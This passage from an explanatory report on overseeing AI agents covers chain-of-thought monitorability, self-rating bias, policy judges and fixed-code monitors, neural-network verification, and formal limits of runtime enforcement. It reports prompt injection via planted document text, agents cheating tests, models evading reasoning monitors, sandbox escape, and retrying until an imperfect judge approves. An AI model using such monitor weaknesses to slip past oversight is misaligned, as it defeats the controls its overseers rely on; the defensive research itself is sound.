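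Bad work benefited most, so the ratings became less useful for telling good work from bad. When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated each patch in the same response in which it wrote it. More reasoning did not reliably help.

Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference. The effect came from the action's place in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just written the action itself. A developer who tests the monitor on stored examples from other models or people may therefore miss the problem.

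The easiest remedy is to send each proposal to a fresh conversation. The developer then has to decide what else to send. The customer's earlier messages provide the context that was the reason for using a language model, but they also expose the reviewer to any text that an attacker has planted there.

### Does written reasoning show what drove a decision?

Reasoning models write out their thinking, the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it might catch a bad intention before the model proposes a call. This works only if the text reflects what drove the decision.

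Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, asking it again with a hint such as a user's preferred answer, and noting whether the answer changes. If the hint changes the answer, an honest account of the reasoning should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own test covered 12 models with downloadable weights, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

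How a model was trained predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from 53.9% for a user's opinion to 35.5% for a hint that appealed to consistency. These figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young applied three methods of deciding this to the same cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

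A monitor's effectiveness also depends on which text it reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint changed the result. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer left it out. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it. A company that sees only the answers would miss most of the evidence. However, the count relies on keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

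A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when it is incomplete. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that reasoning can provide useful evidence without being a faithful explanation. For example, it may reveal that a coding agent is cheating on a test without explaining why. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning of several leading models was easy to follow and contained most of what a person would need to reach the same answer. The study covered ordinary behaviour, and it recommends separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

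Such evasion seems hard for current models. At OpenAI, Korbak, Carroll and Baker tested *controllability*, or how well a model can deliberately shape its written reasoning, and concluded that controllability is unlikely to be a major risk at present. They add that reasoning can be uninformative even when controllability is low. For example, if developers reward a model for how its reasoning reads, the text may improve while the behaviour stays the same. OpenAI has committed not to train its leading reasoning models this way, and began publishing controllability results with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

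*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model's written reasoning can be unreliable for monitoring even when the task is too hard to do without it. The paper separates three things a monitor may want to learn: why the model acted, which steps it took, and what properties its output has. For example, an agent may have to write out a sum to calculate a refund. The sum shows how the agent reached $50, but may not show that it is paying the refund because of an instruction in the customer's email.

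Missing steps are also hard for a reviewer to notice. *Critical or Compliant* (2025) tested whether six models that can read images and text could find planted errors in chains of reasoning. All six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were worse at detecting omissions than contradictions or invented facts. Many violations of procedure are omissions, such as cancelling a flight without first checking whether the customer has already flown.

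A suspicious chain of thought is therefore a good reason to stop an agent, but a harmless-looking one is weak evidence that the agent's next call is safe. ContrAgent's refund rule avoids this problem because it applies to the call regardless of the agent's reason for making it.

### Instructions, a judge or fixed code

The table compares these approaches in each SOPBench domain. Xiao and colleagues used 40 tasks per domain and ran each arrangement three times. In each cell, the first number is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and the second is the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked.

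| Domain | No policy | ContrAgent | Policy in the instructions | Second model judges each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 70% / 65% | 70% / 100% | 58% / 100% | 42% / 100% |
| Healthcare | 90% / 48% | 83% / 100% | 52% / 95% | 20% / 100% |
| Hotel | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 30% / 98% | 15% / 100% |
| Library | 80% / 25% | 80% / 100% | 48% / 95% | 22% / 98% |
| Online shop | 100% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 92% / 90% | 15% / 98% |
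| University | 100% / 8% | 100% / 83% | 92% / 82% | 33% / 88% |
| Vehicle licensing | 100% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 72% / 98% | 20% / 100% |

On average, the judge blocked as much as ContrAgent, but under the judge the agent completed fewer than half of the permitted tasks in every domain. The judge was also the slowest arrangement, adding 1.34 seconds to a typical task of about two seconds, while ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds. In healthcare, the agent completed fewer tasks under ContrAgent than with no policy because it sometimes gave up after a refusal when it could have tried again. In the university domain, the benchmark's scoring did not always distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones, which accounts for ContrAgent's 83%.

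The table does not show that plain written instructions did better on tasks with only one or two constraints. On those tasks, the agent with written instructions completed 87% of permitted tasks, against 78% under ContrAgent, and both blocked every forbidden task. A business with a two-line policy and a capable model might reasonably use written instructions alone. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the completion rates were 18% with written instructions and 100% under ContrAgent.

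The results of this test are hard to generalise to current agents. Switching to a weaker model made written instructions far less effective but left ContrAgent's blocking unchanged, so the advantage of fixed code depends on how well the model follows instructions. Larger models follow instructions better, as GPT-5's 14 unsafe sessions suggest, and models from late 2026 may need a monitor less often on tasks like these. However, fixed code still had an advantage with Claude Opus 4.6, which completed more airline and retail tasks without a violation under Soteria's monitor than under a language-model judge.

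The judge's result is the least likely to generalise. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at recognising valid plans, so one weak judge that rejects nearly everything is poor evidence about judges in general.

The benchmark also suits fixed code because SOPBench supplies each procedure as a tree of explicit conditions, which Xiao and colleagues could compile into contracts. Ordinary policy documents are harder to convert. For the three policies in τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that software could decide from the names, arguments and order of the calls, and left out rules that depended on facts in the company's database. The test therefore supports fixed code for procedures that people can write down this precisely, but offers no evidence about rules like the one on urgent reasons.

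### Google's judge for tool calls

Google offers a language-model judge for rules of that kind. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes the product, which was in preview in November 2026. The judge runs at a gateway outside the agent and receives the conversation, the agent's instructions and the company's policies. Legal or compliance staff write the policies in ordinary language.

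The judge checks each proposed tool call against the company's policies and against what the user asked for. The second check is on by default, even if the company has written no policies. If a call fails either check, the gateway replaces the model's whole response with a denial message and the call does not run. The system logs each verdict with the judge's explanation.

In Google's example, a finance team's agent can search a shared drive, read files, send emails and delete drafts. Its one policy restricts unreleased quarterly results to company email addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In a third case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. No policy covers deletions, but the judge blocks the deletion because the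 user never asked for it.

Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. Such a model calculates probabilities for the next word, and software usually picks among the likely ones at random, so the same call can pass once and fail the next time. Suppose a judge wrongly allows a forbidden call 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. An agent that makes 20 such attempts then has a chance of

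1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

of getting at least one through. A faulty fixed rule makes the same mistake every time. That is worse if an attacker discovers the mistake, but it also makes the fault easier to reproduce and repair.

Sehrawat recommends running the judge without enforcement at first and using it alongside other controls. The agent's instructions must also include the facts that a policy depends on. Without the date of an earnings release, for example, the judge may be unable to tell whether the results are still confidential. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them, so it doesn't provide complete mediation for agents that stream their output.

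Much of the finance policy can be checked without a language model. One line of code can test whether an address belongs to the company, and another can compare today's date with the release date. Only checking whether an email contains unreleased results requires reading it. A company could use the judge for that check alone and code for the rest, so that no argument about urgency or seniority could affect the address check. It could also do without the judge by blocking all outside email until the release, but this would stop harmless messages too.

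The check on the user's intent is harder to replace. Nobody can list in advance every deletion that some user might want, and a rule that blocked all deletions would make the tool useless. But the judge decides from the conversation, and if the conversation includes the planning document, the attacker's text reaches the judge as well as the agent.

### Rules that a model drafts and code enforces

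A language model can also help before the agent starts, by turning a policy into rules for fixed code to enforce. Kambhampati and colleagues gave models this role in LLM-Modulo. An expert and a language model specify what each action requires and changes once for a whole domain, and a conventional checker then uses that specification to check every plan. For a travel-planning benchmark, a language model listed the critics that the task needed, with light supervision, and wrote code for several of them.

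ContrAgent splits the drafting into stages to make mistakes easier to catch. For the rule "refund only after a policy check", a language model first writes a formula with placeholders, such as "no *A* until *B*". Ordinary code then links *A* and *B* to tests from a fixed list, here "the agent calls the refund tool" and "the agent calls the policy-check tool". Finally, the system translates the formula back into English, and a person compares the translation with the original rule. Xiao and colleagues leave fully automatic drafting to future work.

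Ramani and colleagues tried translation without a reviewer. For each PlanBench plan, GPT-5 wrote a small state machine representing the plan and a formula representing its goal. NuSMV, a conventional program for checking such models, then determined whether the plan reached the goal. The results were correct 95.89% of the time, compared with 99.59% when GPT-5 judged the plan directly. The 95.89% excludes the 6.87% of cases in which errors made the translation unusable. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to about 89%.

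NuSMV's reasoning was sound in all these cases, but it reasoned about whatever GPT-5 had written. Some translations passed the check without fully matching the original plan. For a single plan that nobody will review, asking GPT-5 directly was both simpler and more accurate. Translation makes more sense for a rule that will govern thousands of calls, since people can correct it once and the code will then apply it in the same way each time. (Even a reviewed rule can be the wrong rule, of course.)

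A planner can also write checks along with its plan. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes a test for each step and other agents carry out the steps. These tests generally let through fewer failed steps than general-purpose checks did, but they sometimes rejected more correct ones, especially on two programming benchmarks. Because the planner writes both the plan and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both, as with the office robot whose checks came from the planner's own description of the world. A person could catch such a misunderstanding by reading the tests, but would have to read them for every new plan, whereas the 37 rules for τ²-bench need a careful reading only when the policy changes.

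## What exactly is proved when a monitor is verified?

The 37 rules for τ²-bench stay the same when a company replaces its language model, so a careful review of them keeps its value. The main argument for external monitors builds on this and has three steps:

1. The monitor is far smaller than the planner, so people or programs can examine everything it does.
2. Its rules are explicit, so there is a definite statement to prove.
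3. The proof assumes nothing about the planner, so it still holds after someone retrains or replaces the planner.

If all three steps are right, engineers can verify the monitor once and use it with planners that nobody could verify. How much they gain depends on what they could have proved about the planner directly, and on whether a proof about the monitor also covers the system it runs in.

### What researchers can prove about a neural network

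Verifying a neural network means proving that every input in a specified set produces an output that meets a specified condition, or finding an input that does not. In image recognition, the set may contain every version of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and the condition is that the network still recognises the same object. Researchers call this property *local robustness*.

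Verifying a neural network is difficult because there are so many cases. In a common type of network, each neuron passes on its input if it is positive (on) and otherwise outputs zero (off). For any one combination of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools therefore calculate a range for each neuron that covers its possible values across every input in the set. Many neurons are always on or always off within these ranges. The tools split the problem into cases only where the ranges are too wide to settle the question.

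*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool in this annual competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Of these, the tool proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

Most of the networks were small. One benchmark used the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which served as the fallback in the F-16 simulation. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When researchers first checked ACAS Xu, some problems took days and others never finished. The competition now allows tools 116 seconds per problem. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters but accounted for only 18 problems. A benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind large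 language models, tested two, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. They classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Nearly a third of the problems concerned text, but the networks were classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. They decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers a box containing the numbers for a sentence and a collection of its rephrasings. The proof does not cover the language model, and a rephrasing missing from the collection may fall outside the box.

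The 94% also depends on which problems people submit. One team posed 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers that it had trained to be provably robust. The winning tool hit the 1,000-second limit on 5% of the questions overall, and on 14% of those about one of the networks.

Verification tools also make mistakes. In one competition, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool that finished fourth, and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a property proved by only a narrow margin can fail when the network runs.

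None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe contains a large language model, which would have billions of parameters. Even with unlimited computing power, it would be unclear what to prove. The rule "no refund before approval" would become a claim about every conversation in which nobody has approved a refund, and there is no practical way to describe that set of texts to a verification tool. Zheng and colleagues consider both scale and specification severe obstacles for large models, and recommend proving properties of smaller, explicit components and of the interfaces between them.

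A monitor avoids the second obstacle because its rules apply to tool calls, which have names and arguments, and not to the conversations behind them. Scale can also be manageable. The Petri net for the software-release agent, in the version with a separate publishing step, has 20 places, 18 transitions and 32 reachable states, few enough to check every state by program or by hand.

The net is this small because its designers left out detail. In Gu and Zhu's framework, an email might enter the net only as a category such as "invoice" or "complaint", without its text. If approvals also had to carry the hash of the approved patch, the unfolded net would need a separate place for each possible hash, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of places. A monitor is therefore easy to verify as long as its rules need only a few facts about the world.

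The contrast with monitors is much weaker for small networks. One benchmark in the competition combines a network with a model of the machine it controls, and the task is to determine whether a safety condition holds across the whole range of states. Engineers who could prove that it does might do without a monitor, or use the verified network as part of one. But they would have to repeat the proof after retraining the network.

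### From the model to the running system

A proof about 32 states applies to a model of the release process, but the company wants a guarantee for the process itself, with its servers, passwords and staff. Gu and Zhu give a theorem that states when a proof about the model yields that guarantee.

The monitor keeps a record of the facts that matter, such as unspent approvals and whether a freeze is in force. The real system contains far more than the record, which at any moment describes the system either correctly or incorrectly. The theorem is that if the supervisor keeps the record out of every forbidden state, and four assumptions hold, nobody ever carries out an unauthorised action in the real system.

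The table lists the assumptions, with complete mediation split into its two parts. For each one, it gives a failure that can occur even when the other assumptions hold and the proof about the net is correct.

| Assumption | How it can fail | What has to secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct start: the record describes the real system at the beginning | The record starts with an approval that no person gave | Careful modelling |
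| Faithful tracking: each step changes the record and the real system in matching ways | The interface treats a call that deletes the live database as one that deletes a test copy | The interface and the software that updates the record |
| Real harms covered: any state that the model permits is safe in reality | The list of forbidden states leaves out leaked passwords | Careful modelling |
| Complete mediation of actions: no consequential action goes around the monitor | The agent calls the deployment service from a command line | A sandbox, and a separate program that alone holds the passwords |
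| Complete mediation of events: every outside event reaches the monitor | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the monitor | Authenticated reports from wherever the event happens |

The record is correct at the start, and the proof shows that it stays correct after every step. Each step is an approved action, a reported event, or something internal, such as the language model drafting a message. Approved actions and reported events change the record and the real system in matching ways, and internal steps change nothing that the record covers. The supervisor keeps the record out of forbidden states, and all other states are safe in reality, so the real system stays safe.

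Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error. It maps each proposal to an action in the model. A call to a refund tool that takes an account and an amount is hard to misread, but a command line is much harder to handle because the interface would have to work out what an arbitrary program will do.

An approved action must also take effect together with the update to the record, with no outside event in between. The monitor halts if it receives a report that makes no sense in its current state, but a late report of an incident looks normal and raises no alarm, even if the agent broke the freeze by publishing between the incident and the report.

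The theorem holds for every planner, and none of its assumptions are about the planner, but the evidence for those assumptions may still depend on which planner is used. A sandbox that contained an older language model for a year may not contain a newer one that is better at escaping. A company that upgrades its planner can keep the proof about the net, but it should test the sandbox again.

### Monitors that are sometimes wrong

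Gu and Zhu's supervisor uses a lookup table and never approves a forbidden transition. Many other monitors evaluate each proposal with a learned model, a randomized simulation or a statistical test, and they occasionally approve a bad one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a low error rate for each proposal does not ensure a low error rate for the system.

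Suppose the monitor has a 5% chance of approving any given bad proposal, and the planner keeps proposing until something passes. If the tests are independent, the errors add up as they did for Google's judge, and the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten bad proposals and 92% after fifty. Even a planner that isn't hostile can cause this through ordinary retries, or by generating many candidates and picking one that passes.

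These figures assume that the monitor's errors are independent. If it wrongly approves either all the bad proposals or none of them, the risk that at least one gets through stays at 5% after ten tries. If it never wrongly approves more than one, the risk is 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty. A company that has measured only the error rate for single proposals can't tell which case it is in.

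The remedy is to certify the whole set of allowed actions at once. Before the planner proposes anything, the monitor draws up a list of permitted actions, with a guarantee that the chance of the list containing *any* unsafe action is at most 5%. However many proposals the planner then makes, the chance that an unsafe action is approved is at most 5%, even if the planner is trying to do harm. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst planner's chance of getting an unsafe action approved is exactly the chance that the list contains one, so a guarantee that covers all planners has to cover the whole list.

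With fifty possible actions and a separate test for each, the simplest way to keep the total risk at 5% is to allow each test an error rate of only 0.1%. Tests this strict will also reject more actions that are safe. A language model has an unlimited number of possible tool calls, so they can't all be tested in advance.

A fixed rule certifies a whole set of actions without listing them. For example, a rule that refunds must be "at most $42" covers every possible amount, so a $50 refund is rejected no matter how many times it is attempted. A language-model judge doesn't provide this guarantee, because even a perfectly consistent one could be wrong about one of fifty slightly different calls.

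### Adding up the risk

Some risk always remains in a machine with imperfect sensors. Wan and colleagues recommend confining it to the estimate of the machine's state. The monitor computes all the states the machine might be in, given the measurements, and allows only actions that are safe in every one of them. Checking actions against those states is ordinary calculation and adds no further chance of error.

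The car from the braking example needed 27.51 m of free road before the monitor could let it accelerate. Suppose its scanner reports 28 m and is off by more than 1 m only once in a million measurements. The monitor has to allow for a distance of 27 m, so it blocks the acceleration. The planner can't change this by repeating its request, because the request has no effect on the distance. Only a new measurement can change the decision, and each new measurement has its own one-in-a-million chance of being off by more than 1 m.

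Over a whole run, the chance of breaking the safety rule is at most the sum of the risks at each step plus the chance that the design-time proof does not apply, for instance because the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed. For 1,000 steps at one in a million each, and 0.0001 for the design-time proof, this gives

1,000 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011.

The car's monitor checks ten times a second, so 1,000 steps are less than two minutes of driving. An hour has 36,000 steps, and the bound rises to 0.0361, or about 3.6%. The true risk may be far lower, since the bound assumes that every error could lead to an accident and that no errors overlap. Engineers can avoid adding up so many steps by using statistical methods that give one guarantee for the entire run, for example that the true distance stays within the estimated range throughout the trip.

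If a machine has thirteen independent readings and each is within its stated range 95% of the time, all thirteen are within range together only 51% of the time. The error rate of the estimates must also hold for every planner, because the point of the design is that the planner can change. Measuring it on trips driven by one planner is not enough, since another might spend more time near glass walls, which cause scanner errors.

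The theorem has two further conditions. The first is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the monitor. If the planner can bypass the monitor 1% of the time and does something unsafe each time, the system executes an unsafe action at least 1% of the time, however good the monitor is. The second is that the planner's own claims must never loosen the list, though they can safely shorten it. A monitor that skips its checks when the planner reports high confidence can be bypassed, since any planner can report high confidence.

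The Simplex switch, the safety filter and the shield all fit this scheme. A classic Simplex switch receives one command per step and is assumed to have exact measurements, so retries cannot add to the risk and only the design-time proof can fail. The theorem covers one monitor on one path to the controls, so a company with separate monitors for separate channels would need a new analysis.

Under this guarantee, an action counts as unsafe if nobody can show that the fallback could recover from it, even though many such actions would cause no harm. Certifying the whole list is therefore necessary to rule out uncertified actions whatever planner is used, and it is sufficient for safety when the other conditions hold. A system without a certified list might still be safe.

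### A rover that may not guess

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in a physical setting, though only in simulation. A rover repairs equipment and moves cargo near the lunar south pole, and its planner is a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

In one mission, a power unit has failed because of a broken module. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare does not work. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

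The monitor divides the rover's actions into reversible and irreversible ones. It allows a reversible action unless it has established that one of the action's preconditions is false. If the rover drives to a shelf and finds it empty, it has only lost time. The monitor allows an irreversible action only after measurements have confirmed every precondition. One such precondition is permission from Earth, and only a reply from Earth can confirm it.

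To apply these rules, the monitor marks each fact about the base as true, false or undecided. A few facts, such as where the units stand, were surveyed before the mission. Only measurements can settle the rest, not the planner's statements or the inventory. When the planner proposes an irreversible action with an undecided precondition, the monitor works out the quickest set of measurements that would settle the precondition. Often this is a single look at a serial number, which takes 5.7 seconds. If no measurement can settle it in time, for example because Earth will have set before a reply arrives, the rover stops and reports which action it could not take.

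Huang and colleagues prove that under this rule the rover never takes an irreversible action with a false precondition, no matter what the planner proposes or how wrong the inventory is. The proof assumes that measurements are correct whenever they give a definite answer, and that actions change only what the model lists as their effects.

The researchers compared the new rule with one that requires confirmation before every action and one that allows any action unless a precondition is known to be false. In a simplified simulation with correct measurements, the new rule led to no hazardous action in 21,000 trials, including some in which every inventory entry was false and some in which the researchers corrupted every plan that contained an irreversible action. The permissive rule led to a hazardous action in about 7% of the same trials. In most of those cases, the rover had never checked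 the relevant precondition. Ordinary plans skipped the same checks, so the corruption was not the cause.

A second test used a detailed physical simulation with the language model as planner. In 58 runs, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times on its own, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The monitor held back all 23. Under the permissive rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, the rover unloaded cargo onto a stand that was already occupied, and the cargo fell to the ground, where the rover could not pick it up.

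The zeros follow from the theorem. It is more informative to see what happened when the researchers broke its main assumption by making some measurements wrong:

| Measurements that were wrong | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 0 of 5,000 |
| 5% | 2 of 1,000 |
| 10% | 4 of 1,000 |

In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of the rover's measurements were wrong, well within the range of error rates at which no hazards occurred. The rule tolerates some error because a wrong measurement does harm only if it decides a precondition of an irreversible action. But the trials drew the errors independently. A low sun could cast long shadows that make several camera readings wrong at once, and the study leaves this case to later work. The error rate also varied by instrument, and the reading of whether the gripper holds something was wrong in 3 of 64 cases.

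Keeping the rover safe added little time. On the nine harder missions, the median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 when the rover had to confirm everything and 1.13 under the permissive rule. These times exclude the language model's thinking time, which added about 12 minutes to a typical run. Hand-written procedures were more than twice as fast as the language model on routine deliveries. On missions with unexpected faults, the original procedures completed no runs, while the language model under the monitor completed 20 of 21.

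The failures show a limit of the theorem. In five runs, an item ended up on the ground and the mission could not continue. Picking up and putting down are classed as reversible in the model because the rover can undo them when they go as intended, but it cannot undo a drop. No action was hazardous by the study's definition, but the cargo was out of reach. In Gu and Zhu's terms, the list of forbidden states did not cover a real harm.

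### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI in general. Dalrymple and colleagues set out the programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
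- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The figure of 0.0011 for the car would be the second kind. In the car example, the world model describes how the car moves and brakes, and the specification forbids hitting the wall. In the release agent, the Petri net is the world model, the forbidden states are the specification, and the synthesis program is the verifier.

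The objection is that this moves the difficulty without reducing it. A proof that an AI will not cause harm is only as good as its definition of harm and its model of how harm happens. Even a short refund rule can be slightly wrong, as AWS's was, and the rover's designers overlooked dropped cargo. For an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts, the world model would have to cover bodies, markets and the people who read what the AI writes. Zheng and colleagues, who favour explicit world models, partly agree. They write that in open surroundings the link between sensor data and the model's concepts is often incomplete, and that better perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty.

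One reply, from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require. The water-tank shield, for example, could ignore the heater. This works for narrow tasks but helps less with an AI that people value because it can do almost anything.

Another reply is that designers who do not know what will happen can include everything that might happen in the model, and the framework also permits several world models at once. The guarantee then holds if reality matches any of the included possibilities. However, fewer actions remain permitted, sometimes none. Gu and Zhu had to change the deployment system before any safe supervisor could start a release, but designers cannot change a patient or a market in the same way.

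A third reply accepts that verification shifts the difficulty to the world model and the specification, but holds that it is easier to deal with there. Experts can read a world model and a specification, argue about them, test them against measurements and reuse them for the next system. They can do none of this with billions of parameters. The rover study, for example, measured how often the sensors were wrong and then tested how much error the guarantee could tolerate. Zheng and colleagues propose using language models to help draft such descriptions, checking the drafts independently, and having engineers revise them as evidence comes in from the running system.

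AI is also reducing the work needed to build verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition, was built in about two months, largely by Anthropic's Claude models under the direction of two researchers. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers for it. Such progress makes it easier to prove that a system meets a specification, but it helps less with writing the specification, because a verifier cannot find a harm that the specification leaves out.

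The replies are convincing where people can define the harm by a few observable facts, such as a distance, an approval or a power supply, but much weaker where the harm depends on how people will react. To prove that an agent's email will not mislead an investor, the world model would have to predict how the investor will read it, and the best available predictors of that are large neural networks. A monitor built around such a network would no longer be much smaller than the planner, and nobody can yet verify the network itself.

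## What can a monitor not prevent?

An email that misleads an investor may get past a monitor because nobody can define the harm precisely. A monitor also cannot prevent some harms that are easy to define, even if it contains no errors and all of Gu and Zhu's assumptions about the running system hold. The simplest case is an agent failing to do something that a rule requires. A monitor can stop a refund by refusing it, but it cannot make the agent send a confirmation by refusing other actions.

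### Rules that refusal can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and halts it just before a violation. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far in this run. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. An enforceable rule must therefore meet three conditions:

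1. The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor cannot rely on a later step to put things right.
3. Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

Together, these conditions define a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties.

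The rule "No refund before approval" meets all three conditions. "The agent eventually confirms every refund" fails the second, because a later confirmation can still satisfy the rule after a refund. If the monitor halts the agent just after a refund, the customer never receives the confirmation, and if it lets the agent continue, the confirmation may still never come. Halting can guarantee this rule only if the monitor forbids all refunds.

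Schneider gives a similar example from online trade. A monitor can enforce the rule that a seller, once paid, does nothing except deliver the service, but it cannot stop the seller from keeping the money and doing nothing.

Letting the agent try something else after a refusal does not allow the monitor to enforce any additional rules. Schneider points out that a monitor that can either halt a program or notify it can enforce exactly the same rules as one that always halts it.

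There are even some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. A shop's promise that no customer will wait more than an hour for an answer is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But the monitor cannot stop time from passing, which in Ramadge and Wonham's terms is an uncontrollable event. If the limit counted the program's steps instead of minutes, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program, although the customer would still not get an answer.

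The first condition excludes rules about keeping secrets. Suppose a company's agent has read that a merger is planned, and it writes to an outsider, "Let's talk on Tuesday." The email reveals nothing if the agent would have written the same thing without a merger. But if it would otherwise have suggested Wednesday, an outsider who knows this can work out that a merger is planned. The email is the same in both cases, so inspecting this one run cannot show whether it leaks the secret. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as one against sending any message after reading a confidential file. Such a rule can work, but it also blocks harmless messages.

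### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than refuse actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors called *edit automata*, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. Under the paper's definition, a monitor enforces a rule only if its output always obeys the rule and it leaves unchanged any run that already obeys the rule. The second requirement rules out a monitor that blocks everything.

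The main technique resembles a database transaction. The monitor holds back the program's actions but lets the program carry on as if they had happened. Once the sequence is complete and obeys the rule, the monitor carries out all the actions together. In the shop, it would hold the refund until the agent had written the confirmation and then release both. If the agent never wrote one, the monitor would never release the refund.

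Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for every *renewal property* that a program can check and that a run with no actions satisfies. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to points at which the actions so far satisfy it. Renewal properties include all safety properties. They also include the rule that any session with actions must eventually include an audit, which the monitor can enforce by holding back every action until the audit.

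The confirmation rule is not a renewal property if refunds can overlap. Suppose the agent makes refunds 1 and 2, confirms 1, makes refund 3, confirms 2, makes refund 4, confirms 3, and so on forever. It confirms every refund, but one is always outstanding, so the monitor can never release anything. If every session ends, the problem disappears in theory, but the monitor might have to hold back actions for most of a session. The shop would do better to require the agent to confirm each refund before making the next.

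| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by refusing? | Can it by holding back or adding actions? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before approval | yes | yes |
| A refund and its confirmation always come as a pair | no | yes, if the refund can wait |
| The agent eventually confirms every refund, even if refunds overlap | no | not in general |
| No customer waits more than an hour for an answer | no | only if the monitor can answer |
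| No message reveals a secret | only through a stricter rule | only through a stricter rule |

A monitor can hold back an action only if the program can continue without the action's real result. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Many tool calls have the same problem. If a shop's confirmation has to quote a transaction number from the payment service, the refund must go through before the confirmation can be written.

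The monitor could then write the confirmation itself, provided it has access to the email system and the customer's address. But it cannot insert an action that needs a password or key it does not have. ContrAgent's reminder at the end of a session does not insert the missing action, so ContrAgent can detect a broken promise but not prevent one.

### Situations that look alike

A monitor may also lack the facts that a rule depends on. Suppose an email that appears to come from a supplier gives new bank details, and a company's agent proposes to pay an invoice into the new account. If a fraudster wrote the email, the company loses the money. The monitor has to judge whether the email is genuine from its contents and whatever else it can observe.

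Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any monitor can do this. It relates three numbers between 0 and 1:

- The *risk*, α, is the highest acceptable chance that the monitor permits an unsafe action, such as this payment, when the email is fake.
- The *lost usefulness*, β, is the chance that it refuses the payment when the email is genuine.
- The *distinguishability*, δ, measures how much the monitor's evidence differs between the two situations. It is the largest difference in probability that any pattern in the evidence can have between them.

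The limit is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

When the email is fake, the monitor permits the payment with probability at most α. Its decision depends only on the evidence, and the probability of any pattern in the evidence is at most δ higher when the email is genuine. The probability that the monitor permits the payment when the email is genuine, 1 − β, is therefore at most α + δ.

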